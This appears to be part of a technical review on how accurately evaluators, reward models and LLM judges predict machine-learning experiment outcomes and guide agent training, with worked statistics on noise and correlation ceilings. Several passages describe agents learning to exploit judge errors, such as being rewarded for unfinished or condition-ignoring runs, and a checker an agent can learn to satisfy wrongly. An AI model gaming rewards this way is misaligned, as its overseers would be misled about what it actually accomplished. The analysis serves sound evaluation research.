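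Percentages of correct pairs can be converted into approximate correlations. If scores and quality follow normal curves, the difference between two programs' scores correlates with the difference in their quality at the same r as the scores and quality themselves. The accuracy p is the chance that the two differences have the same sign, which gives

r = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

| Basis for the choice | Pairs | Accuracy | Implied correlation |
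|---|---|---|---|
| The more complex program | All 18,438 | 50.8% | 0.03 |
| Jev, a general-purpose selector | 12,438 held out | 56.0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | All 18,438 | 58.8% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 18,438 | 61.5% | 0.35 |
| ForeCritic, neither program in training | 501 | 71.5% | 0.62 |
| Validation scores, after running both programs | All 18,438 | 72.2% | 0.64 |
| ForeCritic, all held-out pairs | 12,438 | 79.4% | 0.80 |

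The implied correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the pairs left after excluding near-ties are easier to judge. Even so, a better evaluator reached about 0.62 on unseen programs, so DeepSeek's 0.35 was not evidence of noisy outcomes.

ForeCritic had the advantage of training on data from all 26 tasks, so it could learn which methods tend to win on each. Knowledge retained from training is part of an evaluator's information, as defined in the first section, so this training also raised the highest correlation it could reach. The results therefore show how much an evaluator can predict from the programs and records of earlier runs on the same tasks, but not that a prompted model could do as well on a task with no such records.

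There is little evidence about new tasks. On 91 pairs from ten other tasks, only one of which was in the training data, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of judgments and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 63.7%. The difference is not significant.

A second trained model gives similar results. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict everything a program would print, including errors and validation scores. Its predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 held-out programs, according to a language-model judge, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted model. It also predicted 78.1% of validation scores to within 5%, against 18.6% for the prompted model, but a baseline that copies a typical record for the task from the training data reached 55.2%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from learning which scores are normal for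 each task, which wouldn't help to choose between two programs for the same task.

None of this gives an upper limit. Lee and colleagues report that a few identical pairs of programs have conflicting labels, perhaps because repeated runs gave different results or because some labels are wrong. No evaluator can be right about both copies of such a pair, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many there are. The ceiling for these 26 tasks is probably at least around 70%, and only repeated runs could show how much higher it is.

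### Ideas that two models implemented

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to repeating its outcomes. The researchers had three language models propose and implement 288 changes to existing programs on eight MLE-bench tasks, asking for improvements in half the cases and for plausible changes that would worsen the score in the other half. Five models then saw the current program, its score, the idea and the edited code, and predicted the new score. The researchers expressed every score change in standard deviations for its task and analyzed 269 ideas.

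Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, with an R² of 0.49, the square root of which gives a correlation of 0.70. It correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of ideas. Kimi K3 did worst, with a correlation of 0.36 and the right direction for 69%. Both models had the same information, so that information allowed a higher correlation than Kimi's. The set deliberately included bad ideas, which widens the range of outcomes, so the correlations might be lower for a normal set of proposals, all meant to improve the score.

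Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each idea only once and don't know how well a perfect predictor could do. On the task of classifying toxic comments, Opus reached an R² of 0.94. Unpredictable variation can therefore account for at most about 6% of the variance on that task, unless chance inflated the R² substantially, which is possible because each task has at most 36 ideas. On the task of identifying dog breeds, the best R² was 0.39, and the main results don't show whether noise or poor prediction was responsible.

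In a separate test, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas on three tasks. Their results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 ideas, and were identical for 25. Half the average squared difference between two attempts estimates the noise variance. Even if the results for the other eight ideas differed by two standard deviations, noise would make up about 27% of the variance, which gives a ceiling of about 0.85 on the correlation. If the main experiment's ideas are similar, its ceiling is therefore likely to be well above 0.70.

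This estimate assumes that the outcome is the score on one test set. Two implementations of an idea start from the same program and may share its random seed as well as its data, so a change that helped by accident could help both times. Bansal and colleagues note that the direction of a small change may depend on how the data was divided. The ceiling could be lower if the outcome is whether an idea would help on fresh data with a new seed, but the results for the 66 ideas don't measure that ceiling.

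Noise also complicates the study's finding that every model underestimates the size of changes. The researchers plotted predictions against outcomes and found slopes below 1, with 0.61 for Opus. But even a forecaster that always gave the correct expected change would have a slope below 1, equal to its R², because part of the size of the largest observed changes comes from things it couldn't predict.

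Opus's slope from outcomes to predictions is 0.61, and its R² is 0.49. Dividing R² by this slope gives the slope from predictions to outcomes, 0.80, so when Opus predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change was about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models. Anyone choosing experiments has to start from the predictions, and on that basis all five models overestimated the changes on average.

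### A weak selector inside a search

Some agents choose among programs many times before they submit one. AIDE writes a program, runs it, compares its score with the best so far and decides which program to improve next. ML-Master also runs its candidates as it searches. Zheng and colleagues' ForeAgent has a language model choose one program from each batch and runs only that one. Lee and colleagues replaced execution in AIDE and ML-Master, and the language-model judge in ForeAgent, with either ForeCritic or Jev, the general-purpose selector that was right on 56% of pairs.

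| Agent | Average score, original method | With Jev | With ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 |

Jev lowered the average score of all three agents. It is right on 56% of pairs, which is better than chance, but in AIDE and ML-Master it replaced measured scores, which were better information, and the search treated its predictions as measurements. When a prediction is wrong, the agent keeps the worse program and writes its next attempts as improvements on it, and nothing corrects the mistake until a program runs.

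Errors also accumulate over several choices. In a knockout contest among eight programs, the best one must win three comparisons. If it has a 56% chance of winning each, it wins all three 18% of the time, not much better than the 12.5% expected from random choice. At 79.4% per comparison, it wins the contest half the time. Adding more candidates does little to make up for low accuracy. Lee and colleagues calculate that, under the normal-curve assumptions, a judge with 61.5% accuracy would need 907 candidates to match what a judge with 79.4% accuracy gets from eight.

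ForeCritic cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 for AIDE and 7.5 for ML-Master, with almost no change in their scores. The 38% of its held-out choices with the highest probabilities were right 95% of the time, so an agent could accept those and run the programs in the remaining pairs.

The evidence on final scores is weak, however, because each agent made only one scored run on each of ten tasks, and scores can vary widely between runs. When Zheng and colleagues ran AIDE three times on a task of telling icebergs from ships, it beat 48% of human competitors on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The averages in the table also combine seven tasks on which a higher score is better with three on which a lower score is better, so a fall could partly reflect improvement. Lee and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive and did not test them for significance.

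Accuracy over pairs can also reward choosing the wrong program when results are noisy. The paper gives the example of one program that always scores 0.60 and another that scores 0.61 in 51% of runs and 0 in the rest. The second wins more often, so a selector trained to predict winners should choose it, but its average score is 0.31. With one recorded run per program, about half the training examples would show the second program as slightly better, and no single example would show how often it fails.

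## Evaluators used to search for actions or train agents

When an evaluator guides search or training, the outcome is the resulting agent's success rate. Each evaluator therefore contributes one data point per experiment, no matter how many scores it gave. The correlation may be computed from only four to seven evaluators, and every step between the scores and the outcome adds noise to each point.

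### From scores to a finished agent

In a tree search, the agent proposes several next actions and the evaluator scores the state each leads to. The algorithm continues from the state with the highest score and goes back to an earlier state if later scores are worse. An overrated state uses up part of the search budget, so the harm from an error depends on how much budget is left.

Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. The agent attempts a task several times, and the evaluator gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The algorithm then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, so in the next round the evaluator scores the work of a slightly different agent. After perhaps hundreds of rounds, researchers choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and test it on a benchmark.

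The random seed affects the order of the tasks and the attempts that the agent samples. Each round starts from the agent that the previous round produced, so a lucky attempt early on can change everything after it. The starting model and training data also matter, because an evaluator may suit some agents better than others. If those are fixed,

result = average result with this evaluator + training noise + test noise

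Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points for the average results of different evaluators, 2 points for training noise, and 1.5 points for test noise. The ceiling on any predictor's correlation with the results is then √(9/15.25), or 0.77. Testing each trained agent three times raises the ceiling only to 0.81. Training three agents with each evaluator and testing each agent once raises it to 0.90, because this reduces both kinds of noise.

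Few researchers have the computing power to train agents with many different rewards. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four, and each training run took about two days on two H100 processors. With four data points, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.998.

### Five reward models in one tree search

In *Agent-RewardBench*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell a right response from a wrong one at a single step of a task. Their 1,136 pairs of responses cover web navigation, travel planning, driving and other settings. They then used five of the models to guide a tree search by a GPT-4o agent on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of websites with images. Without search, the agent solved 34% of the tasks. Across the five models, accuracy on the pairs had a correlation of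 0.981 with the agent's success in the search, with a p-value of 0.003.

Fisher's method gives an interval for this correlation. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.981 and n = 5, z is 2.32 and the standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.94 to 3.71, and converting back gives 0.73 to 0.999 for the correlation.

Even the lower end is high, but the method assumes that the five points are independent draws from one population. The models were GPT-4o and its smaller version, two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and Phi-3.5-vision. Their average accuracies range from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 61% for GPT-4o. Almost any test that separates large models from small ones might have given a high correlation for these models.

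The interval also doesn't account for variation in what the five points share, including the agent, the search algorithm and the sample of tasks. Changing any of these could change all five results. GPT-4o also scored actions that it had proposed itself, an advantage it might not have with another agent.

Men and colleagues don't report repeated searches. If two searches with the same reward model disagreed on 12% of tasks, as the repeated runs did on the coding and biology benchmarks, noise in each success rate would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The ceiling would then be as high as 0.981 only if the five success rates had a standard deviation of almost 13 points, or a range of about 30 points if they were evenly spaced. With a narrower range, a correlation this high would be partly due to luck.

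### Errors that don't misdirect learning

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but many mistakes have little effect on what an agent learns. Suppose a judge passes a share t of successful attempts and a share f of failed ones, and its errors are otherwise random. With c equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

expected reward = f + (t − f) × c

The term f is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when the algorithm compares an attempt with the average. The rest is the correct reward multiplied by t − f. As long as t is larger than f, random errors weaken the signal and slow learning, but on average they don't push learning in the wrong direction.

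Other errors cancel within a task. If the judge overrates all eight attempts at a task by the same amount, the differences between their scores don't change. If it wrongly fails all eight, the agent learns nothing from that task but isn't pushed toward worse behavior. Errors about behavior that the agent never shows have no effect.

Errors are harmful when they reward something the agent can repeat. Suppose a judge passes attempts that reach the right settings page but never save the change. Two of the eight attempts end this way and are rewarded, so the agent repeats the behavior more often in later rounds. Eventually most attempts may end this way, and the average reward rises while the true success rate falls. A test set collected from an earlier agent may contain few such attempts, so this error would hardly lower the judge's measured accuracy.

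### Coding agents trained with different reward models

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models that read a coding agent's transcript and estimate the probability that it fixed the software issue. They were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, with model A raising the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and model B by 4.5. But when each served as the reward in training, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

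Shum and colleagues argue that best-of-n selection tests only whether the highest-scored attempt is correct, whereas training uses the scores of all attempts. They therefore also measure AUC and calibration error. For calibration error, they sort attempts into ten bins by score and average the gap between mean score and success rate across the bins. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

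This shows that a gain in best-of-n selection isn't enough to identify a good reward for training. It doesn't establish that AUC or calibration caused the difference, because A and B could differ in other ways. B's training data had proportionally more failures, came from a single collection of tasks, and included no attempts by the kind of agent the researchers used for evaluation. The comparison also has only two points, with no repeated training runs reported.

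The paper's appendix argues for calibration by claiming that a calibrated reward leads to the same average update as the true outcome. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reward model that gave every attempt at a task the agent's success rate on that task would be perfectly calibrated, yet the agent would learn nothing from the equal scores. Conversely, halving every score would ruin the calibration of a good reward model without changing which attempts are above average. The algorithm that Shum and colleagues use would remove the effect of halving completely, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each task.

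AUC has a different problem. Shum and colleagues pool attempts at 500 tasks to calculate it. Like a pooled correlation, it therefore rises when a reward model recognizes easy tasks, which helps neither best-of-n selection nor training. The results for three reward models on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash show how far pooled AUC and selection can diverge:

| Reward model | AUC | Calibration error | Success rate, best of 32 |
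|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The agent's success rate on a single attempt is 51.6%, so choosing with the SWE-Gym verifier was no better than choosing at random, even though its AUC was almost equal to SWE-RM's. This is probably partly because the verifier can read only 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited their reward model to that length, it could score only 12.5% of transcripts, and its best-of-32 success rate with a stronger agent fell from 74.4% to 67.4%.

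In complete training runs, the agent that learned from unit tests alone reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and the agent that learned from the tests plus SWE-RM's score reached 54.8%. In the combined reward, an attempt that passes the tests gets 1 plus its score, and a failed attempt gets only its score, minus 0.5 if it is unfinished. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an error by SWE-RM can change the order among passes or among failures but can't put a failure above a pass.

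The 3-point gain is uncertain. Even if repeated evaluations had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, which is lower than Bjarnason and colleagues found at temperature zero, test noise alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 16% of the time. The agent with the combined reward also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks, but these tests used the same two trained agents, so they can't rule out luck in training.

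A poorly calibrated reward model had a much larger effect. The agent trained with it scored 8 to 16 points lower on the four other benchmarks than the agent trained with SWE-RM's scores alone, a gap too large to be test noise. But the poorly calibrated model was trained on about 5,000 examples and SWE-RM on about 100,000, so calibration is again only one of the differences.

### Phone agents trained on four rewards

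Wang and colleagues studied agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 runs by four agent models on six benchmarks, and people labeled each run as a success or failure. They then tested 30 judges, combining six prompting methods with five language models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

The most accurate judge ranked 24 agents in almost the same order as the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Each "agent" is one model on one benchmark, with its success rate averaged over 19 to 67 runs. These rates range from 14% to 89%, so many pairs of agents are easy to rank. Eleven of the 30 judges had a correlation of at least 0.95, including one that judged only 84.9% of runs correctly.

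In the training experiment, every agent started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the easy tasks in AndroidWorld. Three of the four rewards came from the same judge prompt with different language models. The fourth came from AndroidWorld's own program for checking the phone's state, and that program also measured every agent's final success rate.

| Reward | Accuracy against human labels | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
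|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards led to better agents. The correlation between accuracy and success on the easy tasks is 0.95, but with four data points its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.999. The checker also has an advantage no judge could match, because an agent trained on it can learn to satisfy its mistakes and get credit for doing so in the final test. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the checker's result as an upper bound.

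Each success rate is an average over three seeds used in the final test. The paper plots the standard deviations and describes the variation as moderate, with the four rewards ranked in the same order for most seeds and checkpoints. The reported computing time of about 100 processor-hours per reward, and 400 in total, implies one training run per reward, so the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

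If two attempts at a task disagree 12% of the time, test noise alone gives the difference between two agents' success rates on the full benchmark a standard deviation of roughly 1.9 points. At the final checkpoint, the agent trained with the GPT-5-mini judge was 4.3 points ahead of the agents trained with the other two judges, more than test noise would usually produce. If training noise added a standard deviation of 2 points per agent, the standard deviation of the difference would rise to 3.4 points, and a 4.3-point lead would be unremarkable.

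The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges are equally accurate but differ in the errors they make. Of the runs that GPT-5.2 passed, 94% were real successes, compared with 80% for Qwen. Training with GPT-5.2 gave a success rate 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than training with Qwen, at the best checkpoint. This fits the idea that passing failed runs does more harm than failing successful ones. But the two agents tied on the full benchmark at the final checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

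Their analysis of the judges' mistakes gives a possible mechanism. With Qwen, at least four of five prompting methods gave the wrong verdict on the same 78 runs. In 71 of these runs, the agent had failed but the judges passed it. Often the agent had ignored a condition, such as a requirement to choose the nearest parking lot, or had finished only part of the task. An agent can learn to repeat either behavior.

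### Chat models

Studies of chat models include more reward models, but their results may not carry over to agents, whose runs are much longer than chat replies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a reward model picks the one correct reply out of four, with a separate scoring rule for questions that have several right answers. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tests, where each reward model chose the best of 16 replies.

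The team also used 17 reward models to train the same chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for learning from a reward model. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table below, the best-of-16 and training results are averages over different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Result of training |
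|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices among 16 replies, but training with them improved the chat model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine reward models that matched the chat model produced gains of 5.4 to 6.6 points. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model but build their own version from the model they plan to train.

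The correlation between benchmark score and training result depends on which reward models the sample includes. Across all 17 it is 0.72, mostly because three of them are deliberately bad. Without those three it is −0.72. Among the nine well-matched reward models it is −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why a mismatch hurts, but they found that reward models slightly prefer replies from the model they were built from. A reward model from another family could therefore push the chat model toward a style that doesn't suit it. They also cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy, because the chat model has little to learn from when replies to the same prompt get nearly equal scores.

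Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, examined reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two replies. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. The reward rose when either was used to train a Qwen3-8B chat model. The chat model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

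Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preferred reply and checked whether the reward model gave the same main reasons. On one benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For instance, a reward model might prefer the right reply because it uses bullet points, when the reference explanation is that it is kinder. A chat model trained with that reward model can easily learn to add bullet points to everything.

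The researchers' "fidelity score" counts a choice only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Its correlation with training results was 0.947 on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The analysis apparently covers seven reward models. The published results for the other six allow a recalculation without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, reported | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
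|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Most of the fidelity score's advantage therefore comes from one failed training run, and Lai and colleagues designed the score after seeing that failure. Two of the other six reward models were also trained specifically to give matching reasons. The fidelity score still does somewhat better without RRM-32B, but six models are too few to confirm the difference. A fair test would apply the score to new reward models before anyone trained with them.

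### Seed noise or the wrong predictor

The data from Malik and colleagues give a rough estimate of the noise in their training results. Results from training with the nine well-matched reward models had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That figure includes both noise and any real differences between the nine models, so noise under this procedure is probably no larger. Results with the Llama-based reward models were 3.7 to 5.6 points below the average of the nine, far more than noise of that size could explain.

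Among the 14 reward models that weren't deliberately bad, the match with the chat model and its training prompts explains about 90% of the variance in results. Noise can explain at most about 10%, so a predictor that took the match into account could reach a correlation of roughly 0.95. Benchmark accuracy correlated with results at −0.72, so it was the wrong predictor for this comparison. Among the nine well-matched models, the results are so similar that noise could explain all of the variation. If so, no benchmark could predict which of them would train the best chat model.

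These estimates may understate the noise in an ordinary training run. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across several settings for each reward model, and the best of many tries usually varies less than a single try.

For agents, the share due to noise is still unknown. The phone-agent results appear to come from one training run per reward, and the differences between the three judges are small enough for training noise to matter. The collapse with reward model B in the coding study is harder to attribute to an unlucky seed, because B was also worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones, but a single collapse doesn't show how often training with B would fail.

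## When the outcome label is wrong or the evaluator's errors change with the agent

Repeated runs average out random noise but not systematic errors. For example, a judge may wrongly accept one agent's failures far more often than another's. Such errors can make a measured correlation misleading even in a very large sample.

### Official checks that missed successes

Many web-agent benchmarks use hand-written rules to decide whether a run succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) compared such rules with experts' verdicts on 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, across five benchmarks. The rules tended to underreport success.

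*An Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports results on each benchmark for the rules and for WebJudge, a later judge that here runs on the model o4-mini. Precision is the share of accepted runs that the experts considered successful. Recall is the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepted.

| Benchmark | Rules, precision | Rules, recall | WebJudge, precision | WebJudge, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
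| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 81.2% | 58.0% |
| WorkArena | 100.0% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 54.1% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 90.0% | 17.3% |

Across all five benchmarks, the rules had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall. The rules therefore counted only about two-thirds as many successes as the experts did (recall divided by precision).

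Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, reanalyzed 1,106 of these runs and found that the rules also ranked a Qwen agent above GPT-4o, although GPT-4o succeeded 9 percentage points more often by the experts' labels. The experts' labels contain errors too. When two experts labeled the same 84 runs, they agreed on 89.3% of them.

The experts counted roughly a quarter of the runs as successes. At that base rate, a judge that matched their labels on every run would correlate at only about 0.6 with the rule-based labels.

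Later benchmarks try to correct the labels before testing any judge. *AJ-Bench*, for example, uses rule-based checks on 155 tasks, followed by manual inspection of the results.

### A correct judge and a faulty check

Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed. The official check accepts 24 of them and rejects the other 16, which reached the right result in a way the check's designers hadn't foreseen. The check correctly rejects all 60 failures.

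Three judges score these runs. The first is always right. The second has the same blind spot as the check, so it rejects the same 16 successes, and it also accepts 6 failures. The third also rejects 16 successes and accepts 6 failures, but the successes it rejects are randomly selected.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Correlation with real success | Correlation with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
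| Shares the check's blind spot | 22 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Same number of errors, at random | 22 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

A team that validated these judges against the check would choose the second judge, which is wrong on 22 runs, over the first, which is never wrong. The exact-answer graders in the biology benchmarks could also have made a less accurate judge look better if they rejected valid answers.

When a judge's errors are unrelated to the check's errors, the correlations multiply:

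corr(verdict, label) = corr(verdict, success) × corr(success, label)

This follows from the same argument as the ceiling, with runs grouped by whether they really succeeded. For the third judge, 0.53 × 0.69 gives 0.37.

If experts relabel a sample of runs, a team can estimate the last factor and divide the measured correlation by it. For the first and third judges, dividing by 0.69 recovers the true correlations of 1.00 and 0.53. For the second, it gives 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation and shows that the judge and the check share errors. If they shared fewer errors, the result could be believable but still too high.

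WebJudge and the rules plausibly reject some of the same successful runs, since *An Illusion of Progress* describes the o4-mini version of WebJudge as overly strict in the same way as the rules. If they do, this version's correlation with the official labels will overstate its accuracy. The table can't show whether they do, because two evaluators can have the same recall and miss entirely different runs.

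### False acceptance rises with the agent's success rate

Li used the experts' labels to study how 15 evaluators judged the four agents. Fourteen of the evaluators use language models, and the other uses the benchmarks' own rules. The agents' success rates ranged from 17% for Llama 3.3 to 33% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Li compared each agent's failures with other agents' failures at the same task, to avoid mistaking differences between tasks for differences between agents. All 15 evaluators accepted Llama's failures less often than the other agents', and Claude's more often, by an average of 6.7 and 5.0 points respectively. Evaluators tended to accept failures more often when they came from agents with higher success rates (the rank correlation averaged 0.80). With only four agents, though, chance could easily produce such a pattern (p = 0.17).

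The raw rates also differ. A GPT-4o judge that read each page as structured text accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent.

False acceptance also depended on the task. The language-model judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, but 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Failures on solvable tasks might be near misses that resemble successes. But the tasks came from benchmarks that differed in difficulty, and the association roughly halved when Li controlled for the benchmark and the agent.

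Li recorded both patterns as predictions in a private repository before looking at judges' verdicts on a larger set of coding agents. The set had 35 configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, run on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with success rates from 20% to 78%. Three judges saw only the issue and the agent's patch (its proposed code change), and the benchmark's tests determined the outcome.

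| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range over agents | Rank correlation of false acceptance with success rate | Change in false acceptance as the share of other agents solving the issue goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 0.83 | −48 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 0.76 | −38 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 0.87 | −39 points |

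Consistent with the first prediction, stronger agents' failures were more likely to be accepted, even when Li compared failures on the same issue. Eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands, showed the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, but they were run on the same 250 issues. Contrary to the second prediction, judges on coding tasks were less likely to accept a failure when many other agents had solved the issue, so the near-miss explanation can't be general.

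### Possible causes

Li doesn't claim that greater ability causes false acceptance, because the configurations also differ in their underlying model and other settings, and Li only observed them. An agent's closing message might oversell its patch, so Li separately tested the message's effect by adding it to randomly chosen judge prompts. Acceptance of failed patches changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, all consistent with no effect.

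Faulty labels could also make a judge appear to make more errors on stronger agents, if the tests wrongly rejected more of those agents' patches and the judge accepted them. Li had another language model, GPT-5.5, review 489 patches without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the sampled patches that had failed the tests but been accepted by most judges, and on 49% of the patches that had passed but been rejected by most judges. Where the judges and tests agreed, it disagreed with them on about 3% of the patches.

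Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the tests. But the reviewer, GPT-5.5, disputed the failure labels on accepted work about equally often for strong and weak agents, so label errors probably don't explain why false acceptance rises with agent strength. GPT-5.5 could share the judges' mistakes, which weakens this check. Li prepared a review by two people, but neither had supplied any labels.

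It's also unclear whether the judges used their information less well or the information was less useful. Li's judges couldn't run the code, and a stronger agent may leave subtler bugs that would be hard for anyone to find by reading the patch. If so, the ceiling falls as agents improve, and a better judge reading the same patches could do little about it. Letting judges run the code, as *AJ-Bench* (2026) does by giving them tools to inspect the agent's environment, would help separate these explanations.

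### Why an old correlation may not hold for a new agent

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the correlation with outcomes depends on four numbers. As before, t and f are the shares of successes and failures it accepts, and p is the base rate. If q is the share of all runs it accepts, then

r = (t − f) × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

Suppose a team validates a judge on an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of the agent's successes and 10% of its failures. The team then builds an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 40% of the new agent's failures because they look more convincing.

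| | Old agent | New agent, if the judge's error rates stay the same | New agent, with more false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Successes accepted | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Failures accepted | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| All runs accepted | 31% | 52% | 67% |
| Correlation with outcomes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Success rate after correction with the old error rates | 30% | 60% | 81% |

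The correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.47 because the error rates changed. If they hadn't, it would have stayed at 0.69 despite the higher base rate. The judge's acceptance rate also overstates the improvement, because it rises by 36 points while real success rises by only 30.

The last row uses a standard correction, (q − f)/(t − f), with t and f measured on the old agent. The correction is accurate if the new agent has the same error rates. Otherwise it can make the estimate worse. Here it moves the estimate from 67% to 81%, but the true value is 60%.

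Li found the same problem in 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, nearly all of them successive releases. Three judges evaluated each pair, and correcting for their error rates on the old version made the estimated difference between versions less accurate in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The average error in that estimate rose about fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so some increase was likely anyway, but in simulations of judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the error rose only 1.7-fold on average.

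Re-scoring a fixed set of old transcripts can detect an update to the judge, but it can't detect errors that the judge makes only on the new agent's work, because the judge still scores the old transcripts as it did before.

A judge can also fail in the other direction. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the final state of the database, but 17.8 points more often according to GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge. Under the benchmark's written policy, an agent shouldn't call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did so about seven times in an average successful conversation, while GPT-4o rarely did. The database check doesn't test for this, but Li's prompt asked judges whether the agent had followed the policy, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

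More runs wouldn't have corrected this ranking. If the company cares about the rule, the label from the database check is wrong. Otherwise, the judge is wrong.

### A plateau on hard tool-calling queries

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with a fixed scoring program on 3,808 office-style tasks. In each task, a model receives a request and 8 to 19 tools, and plans which tools to call. The program compares the plan with a reference plan and scores the choice of tools, their arguments, the order of the calls and coverage of the request. Six judges scored plans from five models on the same four measures, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, with and without the reference plan. Nobody executed the plans, so the labels contain no run-to-run noise.

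Verma and colleagues report that all six judges converge at 77% to 82% on hard queries without a reference. Individual results range from 69.0% to 84.6%, depending mostly on which model wrote the plans. Each judge's average over the five models is between 77.9% and 79.7%.

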